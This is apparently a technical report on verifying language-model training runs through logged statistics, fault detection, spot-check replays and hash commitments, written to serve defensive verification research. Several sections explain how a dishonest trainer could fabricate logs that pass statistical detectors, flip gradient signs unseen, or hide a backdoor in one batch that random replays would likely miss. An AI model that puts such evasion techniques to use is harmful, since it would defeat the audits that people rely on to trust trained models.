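*K2-Horizon* automatically restarted training from an earlier checkpoint if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once. A verifier with the full log can check that each trigger led to a restart, but some restarts may not match a trigger because engineers ordered them manually.

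### Why the norm doesn't give the size of the update

In plain gradient descent, a gradient twice as large moves the weights twice as far. OPEN-1B and most other language models use AdamW, which behaves differently. For each weight, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient:

m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

change in the weight = −η · m/(√v + ε)

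This leaves out weight decay and a correction that matters only early in training. The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. If every gradient in the run were ten times larger, m and √v would both be ten times larger, so the weights would move as before, apart from the effect of ε.

A sudden spike does make a difference, though its size can't be read off the norm. OPEN-1B used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95. Its clipping limit was about eight times its median norm, so suppose a weight's gradient jumps from 1 to 8 for one step:

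| Earlier gradients | Averages before the step | Movement with a gradient of 1 | Movement with a gradient of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | m = 1, v = 1 | 1.00 η | 0.83 η |
| Equally often 1 and −1 | m = 0, v = 1 | 0.10 η | 0.39 η |

The same spike makes the first weight move less than usual and the second nearly four times as far. With these settings, and ignoring weight decay, a weight can move at most about 1.17 η in one step, whatever its gradients. The learning rate therefore limits the update much more directly than the gradient norm does. The norm also doesn't record the gradient's direction, so an attacker can reverse the sign of the whole gradient without changing the logged value.

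A prover could also log the size of the update. Altenbernd and colleagues calculate the root-mean-square movement of the weights in each parameter group and keep the largest value. When they introduced errors into the gradient, this value jumped immediately and the loss rose over the following steps. Their alarm compares the jump with the usual changes during warmup and becomes more sensitive if the gradient norm has also jumped. At the setting they chose, it raised no false alarms in their fault-free runs and slowed training by about 1%. Logging this value at every step would add only 324 kB to OPEN-1B's log.

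### Why the three values can't be reconciled step by step

It is tempting to multiply the learning rate by the gradient norm and see whether the loss fell by the right amount. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the loss on the same batch should change by

ΔL ≈ −η · ‖g‖²

With a learning rate of 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ and a norm of 0.13, the predicted drop in loss is about 8 × 10⁻⁶ nats. But the next logged loss is from a different batch, and the change of text affects it far more than the update does. *K2-Horizon* describes a spike in which the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07, about 15 times the usual fluctuation. The usual fluctuation was therefore about 0.012 nats, about 1,600 times the predicted drop.

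The expected drop on new text is smaller, because noise in the gradient lowers the loss only on the batch it came from. If noise makes up 78% of the squared norm, as in the example above, the predicted drop is less than 2 × 10⁻⁶. The formula is for plain gradient descent and doesn't apply to AdamW. Between steps 2,544 and 11,021, OPEN-1B's held-out loss fell by an average of about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per step, faster than the formula predicts but still too slowly to see from one step to the next.

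A verifier can't catch a fabricated log by looking for steps where the loss, gradient norm and learning rate don't fit together, because these values don't visibly fit together in honest logs either.

### Unusual batches and unstable optimizers

After step 1,300, OPEN-1B's gradients were clipped only at isolated steps, and the norm recovered immediately each time. Donaghy and colleagues think the likely cause was unusual batches, such as ones with few distinct tokens. A page that repeats one line thousands of times would produce such a batch. The verifier can easily test this explanation by counting the distinct tokens in the committed batch and comparing the count with those of neighbouring batches.

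The optimizer can also cause loss spikes on ordinary data. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) studied this in small networks trained with Adam, on which AdamW is based. When the curvature of the loss in the gradient direction, after Adam's rescaling, exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum in that direction and ends up further from it than it started. The loss spiked only when the curvature stayed above this limit for a sustained period.

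A loss spike that recurs at the same step isn't proof of a bad batch, because some spikes occur only with a particular combination of data and weights. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss of *K2-Horizon*'s largest model jumped from 0.9 to 18. The team restarted from step 199,500 several times. Six of these attempts reached step 199,538, and in five of them the loss spiked again within a few steps of it. When the team restarted from step 196,000 instead, training passed the same point without trouble.

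### Numerical faults

Gensyn encountered two numerical instabilities while developing OPEN-1B, both related to 8-bit arithmetic. In one, the gradient norm began to rise slowly at about 116 billion tokens, or step 25,000. This happened because the attention-code error produced gradients of exactly zero, and a scaling factor elsewhere grew steadily to compensate. Gensyn corrected the code and removed the scaling factor. A rule based on the last 810 steps could easily have missed such a slow rise. Separate norms for the affected weights would have shown the zeros much earlier.

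The other instability was much more severe. The program rounds each weight to a grid to store it in 8 bits, and at first the program learned the grid's spacing during training. AdamW responded to small but consistent gradients by making the spacing drift steadily. Once the grid was too coarse for the weights, rounding errors dominated, which made the gradients worse and the drift faster. After about 2,000 steps, the gradient norm of the model's first block exceeded 1,000, while the other blocks continued to train normally.

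Gensyn found the cause by elimination. It changed the attention code, the attention pattern, the order of summation, the data sampler and the learning rate, but the problem remained. Replacing the 8-bit layers with 16-bit ones removed it. The final design recalculates the spacing from the weights at every step, which takes about 2% of the step time.

### Silent hardware errors

A chip sometimes returns a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. It is rare on a single machine but not in a large cluster. Altenbernd and colleagues cite six such incidents in a 54-day training run at Meta and one every week or two in the training of Google's Gemini models. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), these errors caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in Meta's training of Llama 3. These figures include only the incidents that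 somebody noticed.

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits during matrix multiplication in small language models to see what the errors do. The gradient norm was normally about 2. Some errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, raised the norm to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Errors in the forward pass, which computes the loss, never produced such spikes, though every run with errors ended with different weights from the same run without errors. Frequent errors in the backward pass raised the final loss of a model with 350 million weights from 3.25 to 3.37. Recomputing the steps their detector flagged brought the loss back to 3.25. The errors were far more frequent than in real clusters, so these results don't show how often such effects occur in practice.

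Logs can look normal on faulty hardware. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) used machines with real defects. One consistently disturbed the gradients, yet its training loss was identical to a healthy machine's. Another caused a spike near the end of fine-tuning that left the model with zero test accuracy. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) simulated permanent GPU faults and found some runs whose loss settled above the normal level without ever producing an invalid number. This was more common in the larger of its two models.

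Checks inside the computation do better than summary statistics, but they also miss errors. *TrainSDC* (2026) recomputes part of the attention calculation and checks for abnormal growth between layers. It detected 71% of the forward-pass errors injected into one small model and 63% in another. When an error affected only ten numbers, the rates were 43% and 41%. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. At that rate, a run as long as OPEN-1B's would have about 50 false alarms, but a rate based on a single event is very uncertain.

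### Software bugs

The norm, the loss and the clipping record can all look normal despite a bug, as in the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. The training code split each layer across several GPUs but kept a copy of some small parts on each one. Because of a coding mistake, only the first GPU in each group clipped the gradients of its copies, so the copies' values drifted apart whenever clipping took effect. The loss curve looked fine, and the team took ten days to notice the problem and four more to find and fix it.

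*Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, a tool for catching such errors. It monitors training programs that work correctly and infers rules from them, for example that copies of a weight on different GPUs must be equal, or that the optimizer must change the weights when called. It checks new programs against those rules as they run. Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real bugs that had caused no error message, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one training step. The methods they compared it with, including alarms for spikes, trends and anomalies in the training statistics, together detected three. TrainCheck's false alarm rate was below 2%, and a typical set of 100 rules slowed training by less than 11%.

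Three out of 20 is a discouraging result for a verifier, since those alarms use much the same numbers as the log contains. A prover could help the verifier catch some of the missed faults, with little extra work, by logging a separate hash for each copy of the weights. If two copies that should be identical have different hashes, the verifier has found a fault without any statistics.

### Investigating a flagged step

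The cheapest checks should come first, because most flags will turn out to be harmless:

1. Look for a declared event nearby, such as a restart, a change of batch size or an amendment to the schedule. Check that the program clipped or skipped the update as the manifest requires.
2. Compare the step with its neighbours. A single high norm suggests an odd batch, a cluster suggests an unstable optimizer, and a slow rise suggests a numerical fault or a bug. If the log includes the size of the update, see whether it jumped too.
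3. Ask for the batch, confirm its hash, and look for repeated or garbled text.
4. Ask for the hardware error reports, the version of the code, and the gradient norm on each GPU. One GPU with a wildly different norm points to a faulty chip.
5. Recompute the step on another machine from an opened checkpoint. If the same norm comes back, the cause lies in the data, the weights or the code, and the prover can replace parts of the program one at a time, as Gensyn did.
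6. If a different norm comes back, ask the prover to open the gradient it committed to. A gradient that matches its hash but not the declared batch could come from a faulty chip or from someone who inserted it. Errors that recur on one machine favour the first explanation. Without such a pattern, the verifier should treat the update as possible tampering and test what it changed in the model.

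## How often reported statistics expose a tampered or fabricated run

Faulty chips and software bugs leave traces that the engineers training the model want to find, but a dishonest prover tries to make the log look normal. The most direct published test of whether statistics can still expose such a prover comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who built SciCheck, a system for checking training runs in science. They carried out 2,700 small training runs, three quarters of them dishonest, and counted how many each check rejected.

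The statistics exposed strong tampering as long as the prover reported them truthfully, but they couldn't be used to distinguish fabricated runs from honest ones. Re-running short stretches of training caught most of the fabricated runs.

### The experiment

The prover and the verifier train under the same declared plan. The verifier's run, called the reference run, starts from different random weights and uses 30% of the prover's data, but takes as many steps as the prover's run.

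The prover reports 13 statistics for each step. They include the loss, the gradient norm, the change in loss since the last step, the size of the weights and of the update, and several measures of how the gradient's entries are spread. The learning rate isn't among them because the declared plan fixes it. With the separate norms for each layer, the verifier has 15 or 16 numbers per step, compared with three in a log of only the loss, gradient norm and learning rate.

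The verifier applies three checks to these numbers:

- A neural network called an Anomaly Transformer learns from the reference run what normal stretches of 30 steps look like, then scores how badly each of the prover's steps fits. The verifier rejects the run if more than 30% of its steps score above a level that only 1% of the reference steps exceed.
- The effective-signal check measures how far the entries of the gradient agree in sign. The verifier rejects the run if its average is below 40% of the reference run's.
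- The replay check rejects the run if more than 5% of its steps are nearly identical to the steps one epoch earlier.

Separately, the prover commits its checkpoints, and the verifier re-runs ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each.

Nguyen and colleagues used three kinds of model: a simple feed-forward network that separates particle-physics signals from background, a convolutional network that tells cats from dogs, and an autoencoder that compresses and reconstructs handwritten digits. They trained each at about 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 weights, with three random seeds per size. One verifier for each of these 27 combinations judged 15 honest and 45 dishonest runs, 1,620 in all. The researchers used another 1,080 runs to test changes to the verifier's own training.

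The dishonest runs were of three types. In sign flipping, the program reversed the sign of randomly chosen gradient entries before each update. In label poisoning, part of the training data had wrong labels or, for the autoencoder, inverted images. In fabrication, the prover trained for only part of the run and invented the rest of the record to resemble the genuine part. The affected share was 10%, 30% or 50%.

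### Why sign flips lower the effective signal

A gradient has one entry, gᵢ, for each of the model's n weights. Write ḡ for the mean of the entries and q for the mean of their squares. The effective signal is

η = ḡ²/q

If the entries all have the same value, η is 1. If positive and negative entries cancel out, it is 0.

Flipping a sign doesn't change an entry's square, so q stays the same. If the program flips each entry with probability s, the expected value of an entry becomes

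(1 − s) · gᵢ − s · gᵢ = (1 − 2s) · gᵢ

The mean is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2s on average. The effective signal depends on the square of the mean, so it is multiplied by about (1 − 2s)². The exact formula has an extra term, 4s(1 − s)/n, because the entries that flip are random. That term is at most 1/n, or 0.00001 for a model with 100,000 weights.

Suppose the mean is 0.02 and q is 0.01:

| Share of signs flipped | Mean | Effective signal | Compared with no flips |
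|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.020 | 0.0400 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.0256 | 64% |
| 30% | 0.008 | 0.0064 | 16% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

A sign flip doesn't change the gradient norm, √(n · q), or the loss at the step where it happens, so a log with only loss, gradient norm and learning rate can't reveal the flip at that step. However, because η = n · ḡ²/‖g‖², a prover who already logs the norm would only need to add the mean, ḡ, for the verifier to calculate the effective signal, η.

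An honest run's effective signal also differs somewhat from the verifier's. If an honest run would have r times the verifier's average, a run with flipped signs has about (1 − 2s)² · r times that average. The verifier rejects it when this falls below 0.4, which happens when

s > ½ · (1 − √(0.4/r))

For r = 1, the threshold is 18%. Honest runs were usually a little below the verifier, so the thresholds for the three kinds of model ranged from 14% to 18% (r between roughly 0.77 and 0.98). A stricter cutoff catches weaker tampering but rejects more honest runs whose effective signal happens to be low. With r = 0.95, raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.65 lowers the threshold from about 18% to 9%.

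The measurements agreed with the formula fairly well. The check rejected every run with 30% or 50% of signs flipped. At 10%, which is below the threshold, it rejected 29% of the convolutional network runs and none of the others. The feed-forward network at 30% differed most from the prediction, with a ratio of 0.27 instead of 0.14. One likely reason is that the formula compares gradients at the same weights, whereas a run with flipped signs soon reaches different weights.

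The formula also implies that flipping every sign leaves the effective signal unchanged, since (1 − 2)² = 1. But such a run would move the weights in the wrong direction at every step, and the rising loss would expose it.

### Results from the statistics alone

Nguyen and colleagues report most results as F1 scores, which combine the share of dishonest runs that a check catches with the share of its rejections that are correct:

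F1 = 2 · caught / (2 · caught + honest runs rejected + dishonest runs missed)

They calculated F1 on groups of 5 dishonest and 15 honest runs. A verifier who rejected everything would score 10/(10 + 15) = 0.40.

With the original settings, the Anomaly Transformer rejected almost nothing. Honest runs had only 2% to 4% of their steps above the anomaly level, so the 30% limit was far too lenient. Nguyen and colleagues then chose new limits for each kind of model, requiring that each verifier reject fewer than 5% of honest runs. They chose the limits using two of the random seeds and measured F1 on the third:

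| Detector | Feed-forward | Convolutional | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly Transformer and effective signal | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Effective signal alone | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Anomaly Transformer alone | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Best standard outlier detector, with effective signal | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

The Anomaly Transformer was only slightly better than the standard outlier detectors when those detectors also used the effective-signal check. Most of the detection performance came from this check, a single statistic designed for one kind of tampering.

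A score of 0.43 is hardly better than the score for rejecting everything, but this comparison slightly understates the detector's value, because a verifier who rejects every honest run is useless. False alarms are still a problem. On the seed that Nguyen and colleagues had not used for calibration, the combined detector rejected 5.2%, 6.7% and 9.6% of honest runs for the three kinds of model, mostly because one verifier per kind had an unusual reference run. If one submission in 100 were dishonest, a 5.2% rate would mean about five false accusations for every dishonest run submitted.

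The results for fabricated runs were worse, and no choice of limits could improve them. Nguyen and colleagues calculated how often a detector would score a random fabricated run as more abnormal than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the Anomaly Transformer and the two standard detectors never exceeded 0.56 for any kind of model. The Anomaly Transformer was much better at detecting label poisoning, where the same figure was 0.98 for the feed-forward network and 1.00 for the autoencoder.

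The replay check never rejected a run. It tests for nearly exact copies of earlier entries, and the invented entries weren't close enough to the originals.

### Why plausible numbers don't prove that training took place

The prover supplies every number these detectors use. If invented records have the same distribution as honest ones, any rule will reject both equally often, so a rule that rejects 5% of honest runs will catch 5% of fabricated ones. Adding more statistics helps only if the prover can't imitate them. A prover who trained for part of the run, or honestly trained another model, has genuine examples of every statistic.

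Detecting sign flipping also depended on truthful reporting, because the statistics in the experiment described the gradient after the tampering. A prover who controls the log has no reason to report that gradient, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that statistics from a separate honest run would pass. The effective-signal check is therefore more useful when the person tampering doesn't control the log, such as when an employee can change the training code but not the program that records the statistics.

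Statistics calculated from the checkpoints can have the same weakness. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, examined an earlier scheme that tests six properties of the sequence of saved weights to decide which of two parties trained a model. Its designers had assumed that a forger would have at most about a tenth as much data as the real trainer. Chang and colleagues gave the forger all the data and saved the weights every five epochs instead of every epoch. Five of the six properties were then identical for the honest and forged records. The sixth, the largest distance between successive checkpoints, should have been smaller for the honest record but was larger, at 0.021 against 0.019 for the forgery.

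Chang and colleagues propose a better test. The verifier constructs artificial training data that would reproduce the saved weights, then checks whether new models learn well from those data. With enough artificial data, this test distinguished the honest record from seven forgeries in all six of their settings. But it works by choosing the best of several competing records, so a verifier with only one log would need an absolute standard to judge it by.

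If fabricated steps look no more abnormal than honest ones, a verifier that re-runs only flagged steps won't find them. The verifier should therefore choose at least some of the segments to re-run at random, while still investigating flags for other reasons.

### What re-running segments added

For each chosen segment, the verifier loads the committed starting checkpoint, repeats the 50 steps on the declared data and compares the resulting weights with the committed ones:

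error = distance between the two results / distance moved in the verifier's re-run

Dividing by the distance moved is necessary because a small difference matters more in a segment where the weights barely changed. The verifier allows errors up to ten times the largest one found when re-running segments of the reference run.

Combining this check with the statistics gave F1 scores of 0.966 for the feed-forward network, 0.906 for the convolutional network and 0.976 for the autoencoder. The combination rejected every run with flipped signs or poisoned labels, even at 10%, because both kinds of tampering alter every segment. It rejected 4.4% of the honest convolutional runs and no other honest runs.

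The statistics did not improve this accuracy. Re-running segments alone gave the same scores for the feed-forward network and the autoencoder. It gave a slightly higher score (0.922) for the convolutional network, where the effective-signal check had added false alarms.

The only dishonest runs that passed were fabricated ones. Suppose the prover never computed a share s of the segments. Each random choice then has a probability of at most 1 − s of landing on a genuine segment, and the run passes only if all k choices do:

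probability of passing ≤ (1 − s)ᵏ

The bound assumes that every fabricated segment fails when the verifier re-runs it. With k = 10 and 45 fabricated runs for each measurement, the results were:

| Share fabricated | Bound | Feed-forward | Convolutional | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 38% | 49% | 31% |
| 30% | 3% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 10%, the convolutional network's pass rate is clearly above the bound, with 22 of 45 runs passing. In 21 of these, none of the ten choices landed on a fabricated segment. The exact probability of that was 30%, so about 13 such runs would be expected. If the choices were independent, 21 or more would occur only about 1% of the time. The experiment used fixed random seeds, so some runs may have shared the same choices.

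The remaining run is more worrying because it passed even though the verifier re-ran the segment in which the prover had stopped training. The first 35 of that segment's 50 steps were genuine, so its error was 0.58, below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65. A wholly fabricated segment had an error of 1, above every tolerance in the experiment, but a partly fabricated one can pass if the tolerance is loose. Tolerances for the convolutional network ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 because its calculations on a GPU don't repeat exactly.

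The verifier can use the bound to decide how many segments to check. To catch 95% of runs with 10% fabricated, it needs 0.9ᵏ ≤ 0.05, so k = 29. Smaller fabrications require many more:

| Share fabricated | Segments for 95% detection |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

These numbers don't depend on the length of the run, which makes the method attractive for large models. In a run like OPEN-1B's, 29 segments of 50 steps would be 1,450 steps, or 1.8% of the total. At the run's usual speed, repeating them would take about 11 hours on the original machines.

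By the same arithmetic, a backdoor that needs only one altered segment would probably be missed. Ten choices would have a 1.5% to 12% chance of including that segment in SciCheck's experiments, and 29 choices would have a 1.8% chance in OPEN-1B.

### The cost

SciCheck costs more than training the model again. Across all model sizes, verifying one run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as a retraining, mostly because of the reference run. For the models with 300,000 weights, the average times on one GPU were:

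| Model | One retraining | Full verification | Re-running ten segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 24.8 s | 51.6 s | 0.38 s |
| Convolutional | 7.0 s | 12.0 s | 0.88 s |
| Autoencoder | 6.2 s | 14.6 s | 0.34 s |

Retraining alone can't show whether the submitted run was honest, so SciCheck does add something. But the check now takes a lot of compute. For OPEN-1B, the reference run alone would occupy 48 GPUs for nearly four weeks.

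Shortening the reference run can also make the effective-signal check reject honest runs. Nguyen and colleagues trained the verifier's model for as many epochs as the prover's, instead of as many steps. Because the verifier had less data, its run was only 30% as long. The check then rejected 8.9% of honest feed-forward runs, up from none, and 4.4% of honest convolutional ones. The effective signal changes during training, so the verifier has to compare runs of similar length.

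If many provers train under the same plan, the verifier can use the same reference runs to check all of them. Each reference run in the experiment covered 60 submissions. This could work for a competition or a shared benchmark, but a company training one large model usually has a plan that nobody else follows.

Dropping the statistical checks would save most of the money and, on these results, lose no accuracy. The verifier would still need to do some honest training on its own hardware to set the tolerance, though perhaps not a whole run. Su and colleagues calibrate their replay check on a short early stretch and report that training with the check takes 14.3% more computation than unverified training, not counting the calibration. Liu and Sharma report that, for a model with about two billion weights, recording the evidence for occasional replays made training take at most 1.19 times as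 long.

Reported statistics remain useful when the prover can't or won't release checkpoints. They may also catch a careless prover or an honest mistake before the verifier re-runs any steps. Choi and colleagues similarly screen every segment with their memorization tests and re-run only the suspicious ones, though those tests need checkpoints.

### Limits of the evidence

OPEN-1B has more than 3,000 times as many weights as the largest model in SciCheck's experiments. SciCheck used only one dataset for each kind of model, so its results can't separate the effect of the model from that of the data. It also used only three seeds per configuration, so the combined detector's small advantages over the standard detectors for the convolutional network and the autoencoder could be due to chance.

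The fabricated runs all used one simple strategy, and none of the dishonest provers adapted to the checks. SciCheck's high F1 scores therefore don't measure how it would perform against records designed to survive re-running, like those that defeated Proof-of-Learning. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists resistance to such forgeries as an open problem.

Nguyen and colleagues also did not implement the ledger commitments. In their design, the prover commits its checkpoints after each epoch, learns which segments the verifier has chosen, and deletes the others, which reduces storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But if the total number of choices is fixed at ten, a prover who has seen all ten knows it can safely fabricate the rest of the run, and the bound no longer holds.

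They suggest selecting each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that no one can use earlier choices to predict later ones. This would make fabrication only slightly harder to detect. If an average of ten segments were selected in a long run, a record with 10% fabricated would pass about 37% of the time instead of 35%.

Evidence from larger models concerns honest faults rather than cheating. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to test training software before long runs. It reports 61 problems across five language models and three training frameworks. Of these, 32 were silent, meaning that training continued and the loss still fell. One group of checks examined whole runs, most of them 100 steps long, to see whether they followed the declared recipe and trained stably. Of the 21 problems that these checks were the first to find, only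 one was silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed these checks.

In one of those runs, the software had loaded part of the model gpt-oss-20b incorrectly. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, then fell, and the run passed because the checks tested for stability rather than the value of the loss. A verifier who knew the correct starting loss would have noticed immediately. Another fault would have been much harder to see in a log, because the loss looked normal. The program stored the weights in a low-precision format, so 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step stayed the same. Wen and colleagues found most of the silent problems by comparing individual parts of the computation with a trusted reference.

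When SciCheck's verifier re-runs a segment, it currently compares only the final weights, so the prover can submit genuine checkpoints with invented losses and gradient norms. Nguyen and colleagues propose that the verifier also recalculate each segment's statistics and compare them with the submitted ones.

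## Tying the reported values to the computation by re-running steps

A replay that checks the reported values as well as the weights has five stages:

1. The prover commits to the whole log, including the hash of every training state.
2. The verifier chooses steps, some at random and some because earlier checks flagged them.
3. For each chosen step, the prover opens the record and hands over the batch and the state before the step.
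4. The verifier hashes the batch and the state and compares the hashes with those in the record.
5. The verifier recomputes the loss, the gradient norm and the new state, and compares them with the log.

The random choice of steps must depend on a source that the prover can't influence. Su and colleagues hash the commitments to the final model and the saved states together with a public random number that appears only after the prover has posted both commitments. The hash of a later block on a blockchain could serve as this number. Without it, the prover could keep changing a trivial detail and recomputing the commitments until they selected none of the steps the prover wanted to hide.

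A verifier can often re-run all the flagged steps. In OPEN-1B, 343 steps, or 0.4% of the run, had a gradient norm above 1. But an attacker can try to keep the norm below the threshold, so the verifier also needs to re-run the random steps.

With OPEN-1B's checkpoints, the verifier has to repeat about 50 earlier steps on average to reach a randomly chosen one. Re-running whole intervals between checkpoints is more efficient, because every repeated step is also checked. But a hundred altered steps in one interval are then no easier to find than a single altered step.

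### What each check costs

The verifier needs only a forward pass to recompute the loss. The backward pass for the gradient takes about twice as much computation, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one for the layer's inputs and one for its weights. Recomputing the loss therefore takes about a third of the computation of a full step.

The times below are for one step in the main phase of OPEN-1B. They assume that a single H100 GPU works as fast as each of the eight in one of the original machines:

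| Value | What the verifier computes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | The schedule formula | Negligible |
| Loss | Forward pass | About 5 minutes |
| Gradient norm | Forward and backward pass | About 15 minutes |
| New training state | The full step | About 15 minutes |

Computing the new state takes almost the same time as computing the gradient norm, because the optimizer needs perhaps a few dozen operations per weight, compared with about 28 million per weight for the gradient of a 4.7-million-token batch. A verifier who has computed the gradient norm should therefore always compute the new state too.

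Checking the new state is also the most informative of these checks, because the loss and gradient norm depend only on the batch and the state before the step. If a program computes both values correctly and then changes the weights in some undeclared way, the logged values will still be right. They will also be right at the next step, because the program computes them from the altered weights.

### Recovering the gradient and learning rate from two states

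If the prover opens the states before and after a step, the verifier can learn a good deal without the batch. With OPEN-1B's settings, AdamW updates its running average m of each weight's clipped gradient g by the rule

m_new = 0.9 · m_old + 0.1 · g

so the verifier can solve for the gradient:

g = (m_new − 0.9 · m_old) / 0.1

The second average provides a check on g, since v_new must equal 0.95 · v_old + 0.05 · g². Recovering g for every weight gives the whole clipped gradient, and therefore its norm. If the logged norm before clipping is below the limit, the recovered norm should match it. If the logged norm is above the limit, the recovered norm should equal the limit, and the norm before clipping can't be recovered this way.

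The learning rate follows from the change in the weight. With weight decay (λ = 0.1 for most of OPEN-1B's weights) and without the correction for early steps, the AdamW rule is

w_new = w_old − η · (m_new/(√v_new + ε) + λ · w_old)

Take one weight with these values:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0.2 | 0.199925 |
| m | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| v | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The gradient was (0.14 − 0.09)/0.1 = 0.5. This is consistent with v, since 0.95 · 0.25 + 0.05 · 0.25 = 0.25. The bracketed term in the weight rule is 0.14/0.5 + 0.1 · 0.2 = 0.30. The weight moved by 0.000075, so the applied learning rate was 0.000075/0.30 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. If faulty code had doubled the update without changing the logged rate, the new weight would be 0.19985 and the recovered rate would be 5 × 10⁻⁴.

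Rounding limits the precision of both calculations. Donaghy and colleagues stored the two averages in 32 bits, which gives about seven significant digits. The subtraction loses some of these, and when m is a thousand times larger than g, only about three digits of the gradient remain accurate. Rounding affects the norm much less, because the norm depends mostly on the large entries.

The weights are a bigger problem, because OPEN-1B stored them in BF16. Near 0.2, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.001 apart, so rounding erases a change of 0.000075. The verifier would conclude from that weight alone that the learning rate was zero.

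The verifier can instead work forwards, updating every weight at the declared rate, rounding the results to BF16 and comparing them with the stored weights. Suppose a typical weight is about 0.02, where BF16 values are 0.00012 apart, and the step moves it by 0.000075 before rounding. If the applied rate was 1% higher than declared, about 0.6% of the weights would round differently, or about 10 million weights in OPEN-1B. Differences in the last bit of the 32-bit arithmetic would change the rounding of only about 25,000.

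This method suits a prover who won't reveal its data, but the two states must be one step apart. If training repeats exactly, the prover can rebuild any such pair from the nearest checkpoint. Otherwise it has to save pairs during training, so it knows in advance which steps the verifier could examine. The method also can't verify where the recovered gradient came from, because a state computed from an arbitrary gradient would satisfy the same equations. It is therefore good at finding faulty update code but can't detect a fabricated run.

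### Connecting the steps to the released model

Correct steps prove little if they belong to different runs, so the verifier should check that the hash after each step in the log equals the hash before the next one. This takes one comparison per step and no training data. Su and colleagues build this requirement into their format by having the prover commit to a single ordered list of saved states, in which the end of one interval and the start of the next are the same entry.

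The first state in the list must contain the declared starting weights, and the last must contain the weights of the delivered model. If the provider was supposed to train only part of the model, the rest must be identical to the base model. Su and colleagues check all this before choosing any intervals.

A released model usually contains the weights without the optimizer's averages, so its hash won't match the hash of the last state. The prover can solve this by hashing the weights and the averages separately and combining the two hashes into the state hash. If the prover converts the weights to another format or averages several checkpoints before release, the manifest has to describe the process so the verifier can repeat it. Any later training, such as fine-tuning on conversations, needs its own log that starts where the first one ends.

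### The chance of finding one altered step

Once the hashes connect from start to finish, a false log must contain at least one step whose declared batch doesn't lead from the old state to the new one. It may contain only one. If the verifier re-runs 1,000 of OPEN-1B's 80,957 steps, chosen at random, the chance of including that step is

1,000/80,957 = 1.2%

The verifier would have to repeat half the run to have an even chance of catching a single altered step. The bound for SciCheck's spot-checks was much better because it applied to runs where the prover had fabricated a fixed share of the segments. The odds also improve if the attacker has to alter many scattered steps. With the same 1,000 replays, the chance of catching at least one is about 12% for 10 altered steps, 71% for 100 and 96% for 250.

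An attacker who skips work to save money has to do so over a large part of the run, but a backdoor may need only a few poisoned documents, which could all fit into one step's batch of 4.7 million tokens.

A large penalty can compensate for a low chance of detection. Su and colleagues require the provider to pay a deposit, which it forfeits if an interval fails verification. At a 1.2% chance of detection, the penalty would have to be about 80 times what the provider gains from undetected cheating to deter it. This could work for a cloud provider that skips work to save money, but it is unlikely to deter a state or a saboteur.

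### Why honest replays differ

The procedure so far assumes that the verifier can tell a correct result from an incorrect one. Rounding makes this harder, because two computers can run the same step correctly and get slightly different results.

Re-running a step can give slightly different values from those in the log, mainly because the order of addition affects rounding. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the computer first adds 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of GPU split them differently. Changing the number of GPUs can also change the order in which they combine their gradients.

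There are several smaller causes. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Different platforms also produce different random numbers from the same seed.

These differences start in the last digits but can grow over many steps. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings, and still got different models. A verifier must either remove the differences or tolerate them, and tolerating them can let a dishonest prover cheat. Srivastava and colleagues say this is why researchers could forge Proof-of-Learning records.

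### Making the replay exact

Donaghy and colleagues removed the differences in OPEN-1B by fixing the order of every sum on every type of hardware, and the order in which the 48 GPUs combined their gradients. To replay a step on one computer, the program does the work of each GPU in turn. It adds the gradients of each machine's eight GPUs in order, then combines the six machines' sums as ((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6), just as the cluster did. The verifier then only has to compare the hash of the new state with the one in the log.

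This made training much slower. On six machines, ordinary software with 16-bit arithmetic would have been 5.2 times as fast, even without counting the time spent on hashing, and would have finished the 27.8-day run in about four days. To limit the slowdown, Donaghy and colleagues used 8-bit arithmetic in most layers, and by the end of training the loss differed by about 0.2 nats from that of an ordinary 16-bit run.

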